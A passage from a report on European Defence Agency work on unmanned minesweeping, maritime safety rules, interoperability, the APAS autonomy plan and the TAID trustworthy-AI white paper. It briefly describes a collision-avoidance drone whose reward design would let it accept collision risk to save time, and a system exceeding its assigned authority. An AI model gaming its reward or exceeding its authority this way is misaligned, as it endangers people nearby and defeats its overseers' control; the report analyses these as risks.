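The researchers estimated the effect on mines with a computer model. They considered the concept proven, but wrote that no fully developed operational system yet combined unmanned boats with lightweight sources. Navies would also need procedures, command arrangements and a way to plan a sweep and judge its success. The summary describes no trial of boats in formation, the task for which MLM had needed NECSAVE. Later slides by Andersen list sweeping with two boats in formation as a research area at FFI, so interest in it evidently continued after the original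 programme.

EDA announced a third phase, MLM Next Generation, in July 2024. FFI manages it with ten companies from six countries and a budget of about €9.3 million, according to Tringham's *EDA launches next phase of Modular Lightweight Minesweeping project*. The phase aims to demonstrate the equipment in an operational setting. Belgium's Royal Military Academy leads the work on how navies would use it, according to RMA's *Modular Lightweight Minesweeping*. This work addresses a gap left by the second phase. Naval Today's *EDA launches new phase of next-generation minesweeping project* reported that the partners planned a live trial in Norway for summer 2026. No account of its outcome was public by early December.

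### Safety rules and common connections

Jari Hartikainen of EDA told Butterworth-Hayes that international shipping rules did not recognise unmanned systems. For example, the rules call for a lookout by sight and hearing, but an unmanned boat has nobody aboard to keep one. The Safety and Regulations for European Unmanned Maritime Systems (SARUMS) project aimed to give navies a safety framework based on managing risk.

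A risk-based approach generally starts by identifying what could go wrong, how likely it is and how much harm it would do. The operator then adds precautions until the remaining risk is acceptable. A small survey vehicle in a closed bay would need few precautions, while ETMA, which can reach 30 knots, would need many more near a ferry route. The approach suits a field in which vehicles differ so much, but it relies heavily on the judgement of whoever estimates the risks.

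The first official public version was EDA's *Best Practice Guide for Unmanned Maritime Systems Handling, Operations, Design and Regulations* (2022), with annexes on conduct and on sensing and avoiding other vessels. SARUMS continues as a working group. In 2025 EDA led a second round of sense-and-avoid trials with unmanned boats at REPMUS, a large annual exercise off Portugal. EDA's magazine gives no results from the trials.

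Two accidents at one exercise suggest that the problem is still a practical one. *European navies test new drone tech for undersea operations* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) reports that two German surface drones collided during a demonstration. A fishing boat also strayed into the exercise zone and hit a French underwater vehicle, which the organisers had to withdraw. It is unclear whether the operators were following the guide.

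The success of STANDIN, the project on standards and interfaces, depended more on outsiders, because manufacturers had to agree to its recommendation. In January 2026 Juergen Scraback, who heads maritime capability development at the European Defence Agency, said of unmanned systems, "They all have different batteries and chargers." More than 15 years after ministers signed the arrangement, navies still could not rely on even batteries and chargers being interchangeable.

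The remark is strong evidence against the programme's broad aim but weaker evidence against STANDIN itself, because it is unclear from the public documents whether STANDIN's recommendation covered batteries. Navies also had less influence over battery designs because, as Butterworth-Hayes reports, they had left general battery research mostly to civilian industry.

Shared methods of exchanging data have been more successful. In the SALSA trial, modems from several manufacturers worked in one network, and the partners planned to propose their method as a NATO standard. At REPMUS 2025, a Ukrainian command system used the NATO standard STANAG 4817 to connect more than a hundred drones, submarines and aircraft. Janes describes STANAG 4817 as a common architecture with shared interfaces for controlling unmanned maritime systems.

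STANDIN probably did not settle the problem, since EDA returned to it with INTERACT, a project on an interoperability standard for unmanned systems in the air, on land and at sea. The project presented its recommendations in 2023, after more than two years of work (EDA, 2023). Manufacturers may accept a common message format more readily than a common battery, since it opens new markets without requiring them to redesign their vehicles.

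### The work EDA runs and the work it supports

EDA managed SABUVIS II, a €3.7 million project on swarms of underwater vehicles, some of which swim like animals. Poland led it with Germany, Portugal and Slovenia, and it ended in February 2026. The partners tested mixed groups of underwater and surface vehicles in Poland, Germany and Portugal, building on SALSA's communications work. EDA (2026) reports that the vehicles exchanged data reliably, kept formation and adapted their missions. It also says a swarm can carry on when one vehicle fails, but gives no swarm sizes or failure rates. It names surveillance, harbour security and protecting infrastructure as the uses, so the project is only indirect evidence about mine clearance.

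Belgium leads a larger project on mines outside the agency, under PESCO, the EU framework in which governments make binding commitments to develop military capabilities together. Ten countries have joined since 2018, and they expect to finish in 2035. PESCO's *Maritime (semi) Autonomous Systems for Mine Countermeasures (MAS MCM)* lists EDA support as "No".

The PESCO project is linked to E=MCM, in which 21 companies led by Naval Group Belgium aim to build and demonstrate a network of unmanned vehicles and decision aids. The European Defence Fund, which the European Commission runs, finances E=MCM. According to Naval Technology, E=MCM started in November 2024, should last three years and follows an earlier project called MIRICLE. It aims to reach technology readiness level 6, a demonstration in a relevant environment.

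E=MCM is also meant to be a "system of systems", the idea behind the UMS programme. EDA's plan for that programme aimed for technical solutions by 2018. Several of the same countries take part in the newer work, so some expertise probably carried over, but neither PESCO nor Naval Technology credits the UMS projects.

FFI, which led MLM, also led 18 partners from 11 countries in a bid to the Defence Fund for autonomous heavy minesweeping, according to TED's *Support to EDF Eurosweep* (2026). EDA's projects gave the institute years of experience with the technology, but the bid was for Commission money.

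The Portuguese navy leads the REPMUS exercise, and EDA co-organises it. The 2025 edition brought together 24 nations and about 300 unmanned platforms (EDA, 2025). The 2026 edition again had 300 unmanned systems, with more than 3,700 participants and representatives of 36 navies (NATO, 2026). The exercise gives engineers a chance to find faults at sea. These figures show wide interest but do not measure how well the vehicles clear mines.

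### Where divers and operators are still needed

Minehunting clearly advanced in the 2025 exercise, where the German navy used up to six Quadroin underwater vehicles at once to look for dummy mines. Some searched the seabed while others went directly to suspicious objects and filmed them. A Portuguese diving commander told Gosselin-Malo that this was the first year they had both detected and identified mines in a single mission. NECSAVE had set out to divide the work in a similar way.

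The French navy's procedure was more typical. Its A9-M vehicle surveyed the seabed, specialists examined the sonar data on shore, and divers or remotely operated vehicles confirmed the possible mines. According to a French officer, human operators still classify most sonar data after removing it from the vehicle. The next step would be artificial intelligence that classifies objects during the mission. The vehicle would then need to send only each object's position and classification, which even a slow acoustic link can carry, but operators would have to trust the classification until the vehicle returned and they could check it.

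Unmanned vehicles also create work for their crews. A British team wrapped an overheating vehicle in blankets and launched it earlier in the day. Andreas Montag, who heads unmanned maritime systems in a German minesweeping squadron, told Gosselin-Malo that controlling several robots at once takes more coordination and more people. Unmanned vehicles may therefore not reduce the number of people navies need, though they let those people work farther from the mines.

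## How the agency's work moved from unmanned vehicles to autonomy and AI

Most unmanned vehicles still need at least one operator each. *The EDA Action Plan on Autonomous Systems* (2024) notes that such vehicles can increase the demand for personnel instead of reducing it. The European Defence Agency wants the vehicles to make more decisions themselves and to coordinate with each other.

This brochure summarises the Action Plan on Autonomous Systems (APAS), which was approved on 11 January 2024. EDA's earlier projects used automation and autonomy for particular tasks, such as avoiding an aircraft or clearing a minefield, whereas APAS is about autonomy itself, on land as well as in the air and at sea.

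### What the action plan contains

APAS runs to 2038 in three phases of about five years each. Three strands of work continue through all of them. The first strand improves single vehicles and how people work with them. The second gets vehicles to cooperate. The third combines crewed and unmanned systems in teams, with swarms that are "close-to-fully autonomous".

EDA excludes lethal autonomous weapons from the third strand. The brochure does not define them, but the exclusion presumably covers weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. The plan still includes armed systems. The EU capability priorities behind it include armed drones and loitering munitions, and one of its three main applications is "joint fires", in which crewed and unmanned systems attack targets together. The other two are swarms for surveillance and swarms for logistics. EDA wants flagship projects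 to bring all three to technology readiness level (TRL) 6 first and to higher levels later.

The plan has 94 action lines, or proposals for work, of which 66 concern technology. Eleven of these explore new ideas, 30 develop technology up to technology readiness level 6, and 25 develop it beyond that level. The other 28 action lines deal with testing, standards, certification, regulation, terminology and coordination. The brochure gives no budget for any of the 94. Governments can pursue them through EDA projects or the European Defence Fund.

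### Why a learning system is hard to test

A preset avoidance manoeuvre might be "if an aircraft will pass within 500 metres, turn right at three degrees a second". An engineer can read this rule, list the encounters that matter and check the response to each. The response of a neural network trained to avoid aircraft depends on a very large number of values set during training rather than on a readable rule. Even if the network responds correctly in two similar encounters, it may respond wrongly in one that falls between them.

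Testing every case soon becomes impractical. If eight features of an encounter, such as speed, direction and visibility, can each take ten values, there are 100 million combinations. At one simulation per second, running them all would take more than three years.

Engineers can test a random sample instead. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent encounters is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives n ≈ 3/p, so it takes about three million encounters without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the system fails less than once in a million. The result applies only if the test encounters resemble the real ones, and in war an enemy tries to make them different.

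EDA argues that tests based on listed cases are inadequate because autonomous systems "adapt and learn with each interaction". That description fits only systems that keep learning in service. Developers can also freeze a network's values after training, so that the test results still apply to it. A frozen network can still encounter too many situations to test them all, but if a system keeps learning, its earlier test results also go out of date.

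### What this means for approval

An aircraft certificate normally covers a particular design. If training can change how the aircraft behaves, the certifying authority also has to examine the training data and the process for approving updates. The European Defence Agency therefore suggests including learning and "continuous surveillance" in certification. It also proposes matching the amount of evidence to the risk, since a small supply robot on a closed range needs less scrutiny than a large drone near an airport.

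Groups of vehicles are harder to certify than single vehicles. Two vehicles that are safe on their own may both move into the same gap when they try to avoid each other, so testers have to examine the group as well as its members. National rules also differ, so a manufacturer may have to give different evidence to several national authorities.

EDA wants new test ranges, simulations and shared methods. It has proposed a European platform where countries could test autonomous systems under common procedures, but the action line covers only a business case to help governments decide whether to build it.

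### The white paper on trustworthy AI

*Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), a white paper by the EDA working group of the same name (TAID), addresses many of these problems. The group worked under a separate EDA plan on artificial intelligence. Its members were volunteers, and ten of the paper's 16 listed authors came from companies, including Airbus, Thales and MBDA. The paper's recommendations do not bind governments.

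The group uses the definition of AI from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), under which an AI system infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The EU's AI Act uses a similar definition and excludes simpler software that only follows rules written by people. A preset avoidance turn would therefore not count as AI, but a neural network that had learned when to turn would. The boundary is less clear for symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from facts and rules that experts have encoded, and which the group also covers. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes.

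The white paper lists 45 properties for judging a system, from accuracy and explainability to European sovereignty. Some are easy to confuse, such as generalisation and robustness. A mine classifier generalises if it recognises mines on a type of seabed absent from its training data, and it is robust if it keeps working when the sonar signal is noisy. The group defines robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances". No test can establish that, so a buyer would have to specify the circumstances.

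The developers use these properties to assess risk. If the risk is that a vehicle misses a mine, for example, they estimate how likely this is and how much harm it would do, then choose a measure, such as the share of dummy mines found in rough water. They do this before the critical design review, while they can still change the design. Trials then show whether the changes worked, and the military customer decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

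In war, there may be no time to repeat the whole process. The working group gives the example of an enemy who covers missile batteries with vegetation overnight, so that an aircraft's detection system no longer recognises them. The developers would want to retrain the system before the next day's mission. The group recommends agreeing a staged procedure for such updates with the approving authorities, but does not say how much safety evidence they could give up for speed. Its white paper is also inconsistent about how urgent the problem is. Elsewhere in the paper, the group dismisses the similar trick of painting tanks pink as "a very remote concern", because more basic abilities are still missing.

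One partial solution is runtime assurance, which means monitoring a system while it operates. A simple program could check each turn a neural network proposes and replace an unsafe one with a preset manoeuvre. Engineers can test the simple program by conventional methods. But it has to detect danger early enough for the preset manoeuvre to work, so testing before use is still necessary.

The group also warns against relying on human operators as the backup for every failure. An operator who has watched a reliable machine for hours may be bored or out of practice when it fails. The group wants designers to model fatigue and lost links, and to always make clear whether the person or the machine has control. It accepts that some urgent tasks may leave no time for human intervention, but wants fail-safe mechanisms for them.

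### The dispute over levels of autonomy

People often rate autonomy on a scale from 0, where a person does everything, to 5, where the machine operates without human help. The European Defence Agency objects that such scales leave out how people and machines work together, and treat autonomy as fixed when it is a continuum. The US defence department, NATO and JARUS (an international group of drone regulators) also define autonomy differently.

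A single number cannot measure a large drone's autonomy over a whole flight, because its pilot may choose the route, an automatic system may land it, and a preset response may take over if the control link fails.

Yet regulators find levels useful because they need to know what they are approving. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, limited its first usable guidance on machine learning to "Level 1" applications, in which AI assists a person. EDA itself includes autonomy levels among the topics for its planned terminology. The TAID group is also inconsistent, since it calls for "dynamic degrees of autonomy" that adapt to the operator but uses levels 0 to 5 in one of its requirements.

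Rating each function separately would address part of EDA's objection. A drone could have one rating for navigation and another for collision avoidance, with a record of who can change those ratings during a flight. Regulators would still have something definite to approve.

### A collision-avoidance case

The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025), the group's annex of nine use cases, includes a drone that learns to avoid other aircraft, some of which do not transmit their positions. The drone would be trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulation, receives points for good results, and over many attempts comes to prefer the actions that earn more points.

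The choice of points is a safety decision. The annex suggests shorter missions as one goal. Suppose the designers deduct 1,000 points for a collision and one point for each second of delay. A 1% risk of collision then means an average loss of ten points, so the program would score higher by taking that risk to save 11 seconds. A much larger collision penalty, or a hard limit on collision risk, would prevent this trade.

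The annex assesses three kinds of effect:

- **On development:** simulations may not represent real encounters accurately, and the system may prove unreliable in unfamiliar conditions.
- **On the operator:** it may be hard to show the pilot the whole manoeuvre in advance, so the pilot has to watch indicators of whether it will work.
- **On the mission:** the drone could finish faster and operate in more difficult environments.

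The annex then labels these effects with codes from the white paper. For development, the codes mark explainability and design cost as risks but leave out reliability and robustness, which the accompanying text raises. The list of people involved includes remote pilots and pilots nearby but omits air traffic controllers, who would have to handle the consequences of an unexpected turn.

The use case has no requirements of its own, so a designer would have to use the general ones in the white paper. These would mean showing the pilot who has control, rehearsing a lost link and letting the pilot redirect the drone. Redirection by the pilot would be unrealistic in an emergency escape, which has to be automatic. For the escape, the designer would need the fail-safe mechanisms that the group wants for urgent tasks, along with a numerical limit on failures.

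Existing standards are of limited help. In 2025, the white paper described a nearly complete civil aviation standard for machine learning. The standard's first edition was to cover only "offline supervised learning", in which a system learns from labelled examples before entering service, so it would not apply to a drone that learned through trial and error.

### How much came from the older projects

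The clearest documented link between EDA's earlier work on unmanned vehicles and its current work on autonomy is in the maritime field. EDA's maritime autonomy page presents the UMS programme as part of the research background to its present work under APAS, but does not identify any UMS result that shaped the plan. The page also lists SARUMS, the group on safety rules for unmanned vessels, as ongoing.

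Neither the APAS brochure nor the TAID white paper and its annex of use cases mentions MIDCAS or the UMS programme. The European Defence Agency (EDA) credits industry and projects under three EU funding programmes with providing the plan's starting point, and it gives the war in Ukraine as a reason for the work. A diagram of sources includes EDA's own activities but doesn't name any projects. The full plan may contain more detail than the brochure, so the omission is only moderate evidence that MIDCAS and the UMS programme did not influence the later work.

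The white paper is stronger evidence because its bibliography has 126 entries, including civil aviation guidance, NASA reports and newer EU-funded projects such as EICACS, which is on air combat systems. The group wrote a use case about avoiding aircraft that do not transmit their positions, but did not cite MIDCAS, a project in which EDA had spent years on that problem and flown a drone against real aircraft. If MIDCAS had directly shaped the group's thinking, one would expect a reference to it here.

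APAS includes detect and avoid, underwater mine warfare and incompatible interfaces, all of which EDA had worked on before. This overlap is only weak evidence that APAS grew out of the earlier work, because anyone planning to use many unmanned vehicles would run into the same problems.

EDA's institutions have influenced its new plans for autonomy and AI more clearly than its vehicle projects have. The agency's use case on certification relies on its existing guidebook of airworthiness criteria for military aircraft. The white paper also proposes using EDA's network of more than 300 military test centres. Some experience from the older projects probably reached the new plans through staff and national experts, but the public documents do not show how much.

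### Navigation, field trials and a new network

EDA has continued its work on drones in shared airspace with the Unmanned Aircraft Systems Single European Sky Experimental Integration (USEXI) project. The project aims to keep drones navigating when an enemy jams satellite signals, according to Unmanned Airspace's *New EDA project focuses on military drones in European airspace*. Its AIRSENSE system uses AI and sensors to work out where the drone is.

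Drones usually combine satellite positions with inertial sensors, as García Samartín, Ferrero Micó and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evolution of Robust Navigation Towards the Aerial Environment*. These sensors measure acceleration and rotation, so they keep working without a satellite signal, but their errors build up. A constant acceleration error b produces a position error of roughly ½bt² after t seconds. An error of 0.001 metres per second squared would put the drone about 180 metres off after ten minutes.

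Other sensors can correct this drift, but using AI to do this raises the testing problem again. A system that matched camera images to a map, for example, might report the wrong location with high confidence. To share airspace safely, a drone would need a reliable estimate of its possible error as well as its position.

The 2025 field trials matched APAS more closely. In the APAS brochure, EDA had named such campaigns as a way to assess systems at TRL 5 and above, and it focused the trials on logistics, one of the plan's three main applications. Before the trials, EDA checked whether each system met safety and reliability standards, as Defence Industry Europe reported in *EDA tests autonomous systems in preparation for 2025 Operational Experimentation (OPEX) campaign*.

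The OPEX campaign was the first of its kind at EU level (European Defence Agency, *First EU-level OPEX campaign tests UAV and UGV systems in Italy*, 2025). It lasted five weeks and tested ground and air vehicles in simulated battlefield conditions (European Defence Agency, *OPEX 2025*, 2025). The agency's executive briefing, *Autonomous Systems for Cross-Domain Logistics* (European Defence Agency, 2025), lists 18 vehicles from six companies, including Schiebel's S-100 unmanned helicopter and ground robots from ARX Robotics. The companies demonstrated their systems on 3 July at an Italian army centre in Montelibretti, near Rome.

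EDA's main conclusion was that the data would help armed forces adopt these systems faster. That is plausible, since soldiers can find practical problems that laboratory tests would not reveal. But short trials provide little information about rare failures. Even 300 supply runs without a failure would show only that the failure rate in similar conditions was probably below 1%.

APAS also created the Autonomous Systems Community of Interest, a network of officials, companies and researchers. EDA announced the network's second conference for November 2025 in Tallinn, with speakers from Ukraine and support from the robot maker Milrem. Network members can suggest changes when EDA reviews the plan. This gives the agency access to practical experience, but it also lets companies influence a plan that could create demand for their products.

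### Faster rules and assurance before use

In the APAS brochure, the European Defence Agency complains that technology changes faster than regulation and that national rules are fragmented. The complaint is most convincing where authorities repeat each other's work. If one country has thoroughly tested a drone's collision avoidance, a second gains little from repeating the tests, and accepting the first country's results would save time without making the drone less safe.

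The complaint is weaker when it concerns the amount of testing, because vehicles running the same trained network share the same hidden faults, and one unusual situation could make a whole swarm fail together. The European Defence Agency's white paper also lists the danger that a system could exceed its assigned authority and cause an unintended attack or escalation, which a later software fix would not undo.

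Urgency can still justify using a system with less evidence, especially when the alternative is sending people into danger. A supply robot that sometimes gets stuck may be worth using under fire, while the same failure rate would be unacceptable in a drone flying near airliners. Neither APAS nor the white paper sets a minimum standard for these cases, so national authorities have to decide how much evidence is enough.
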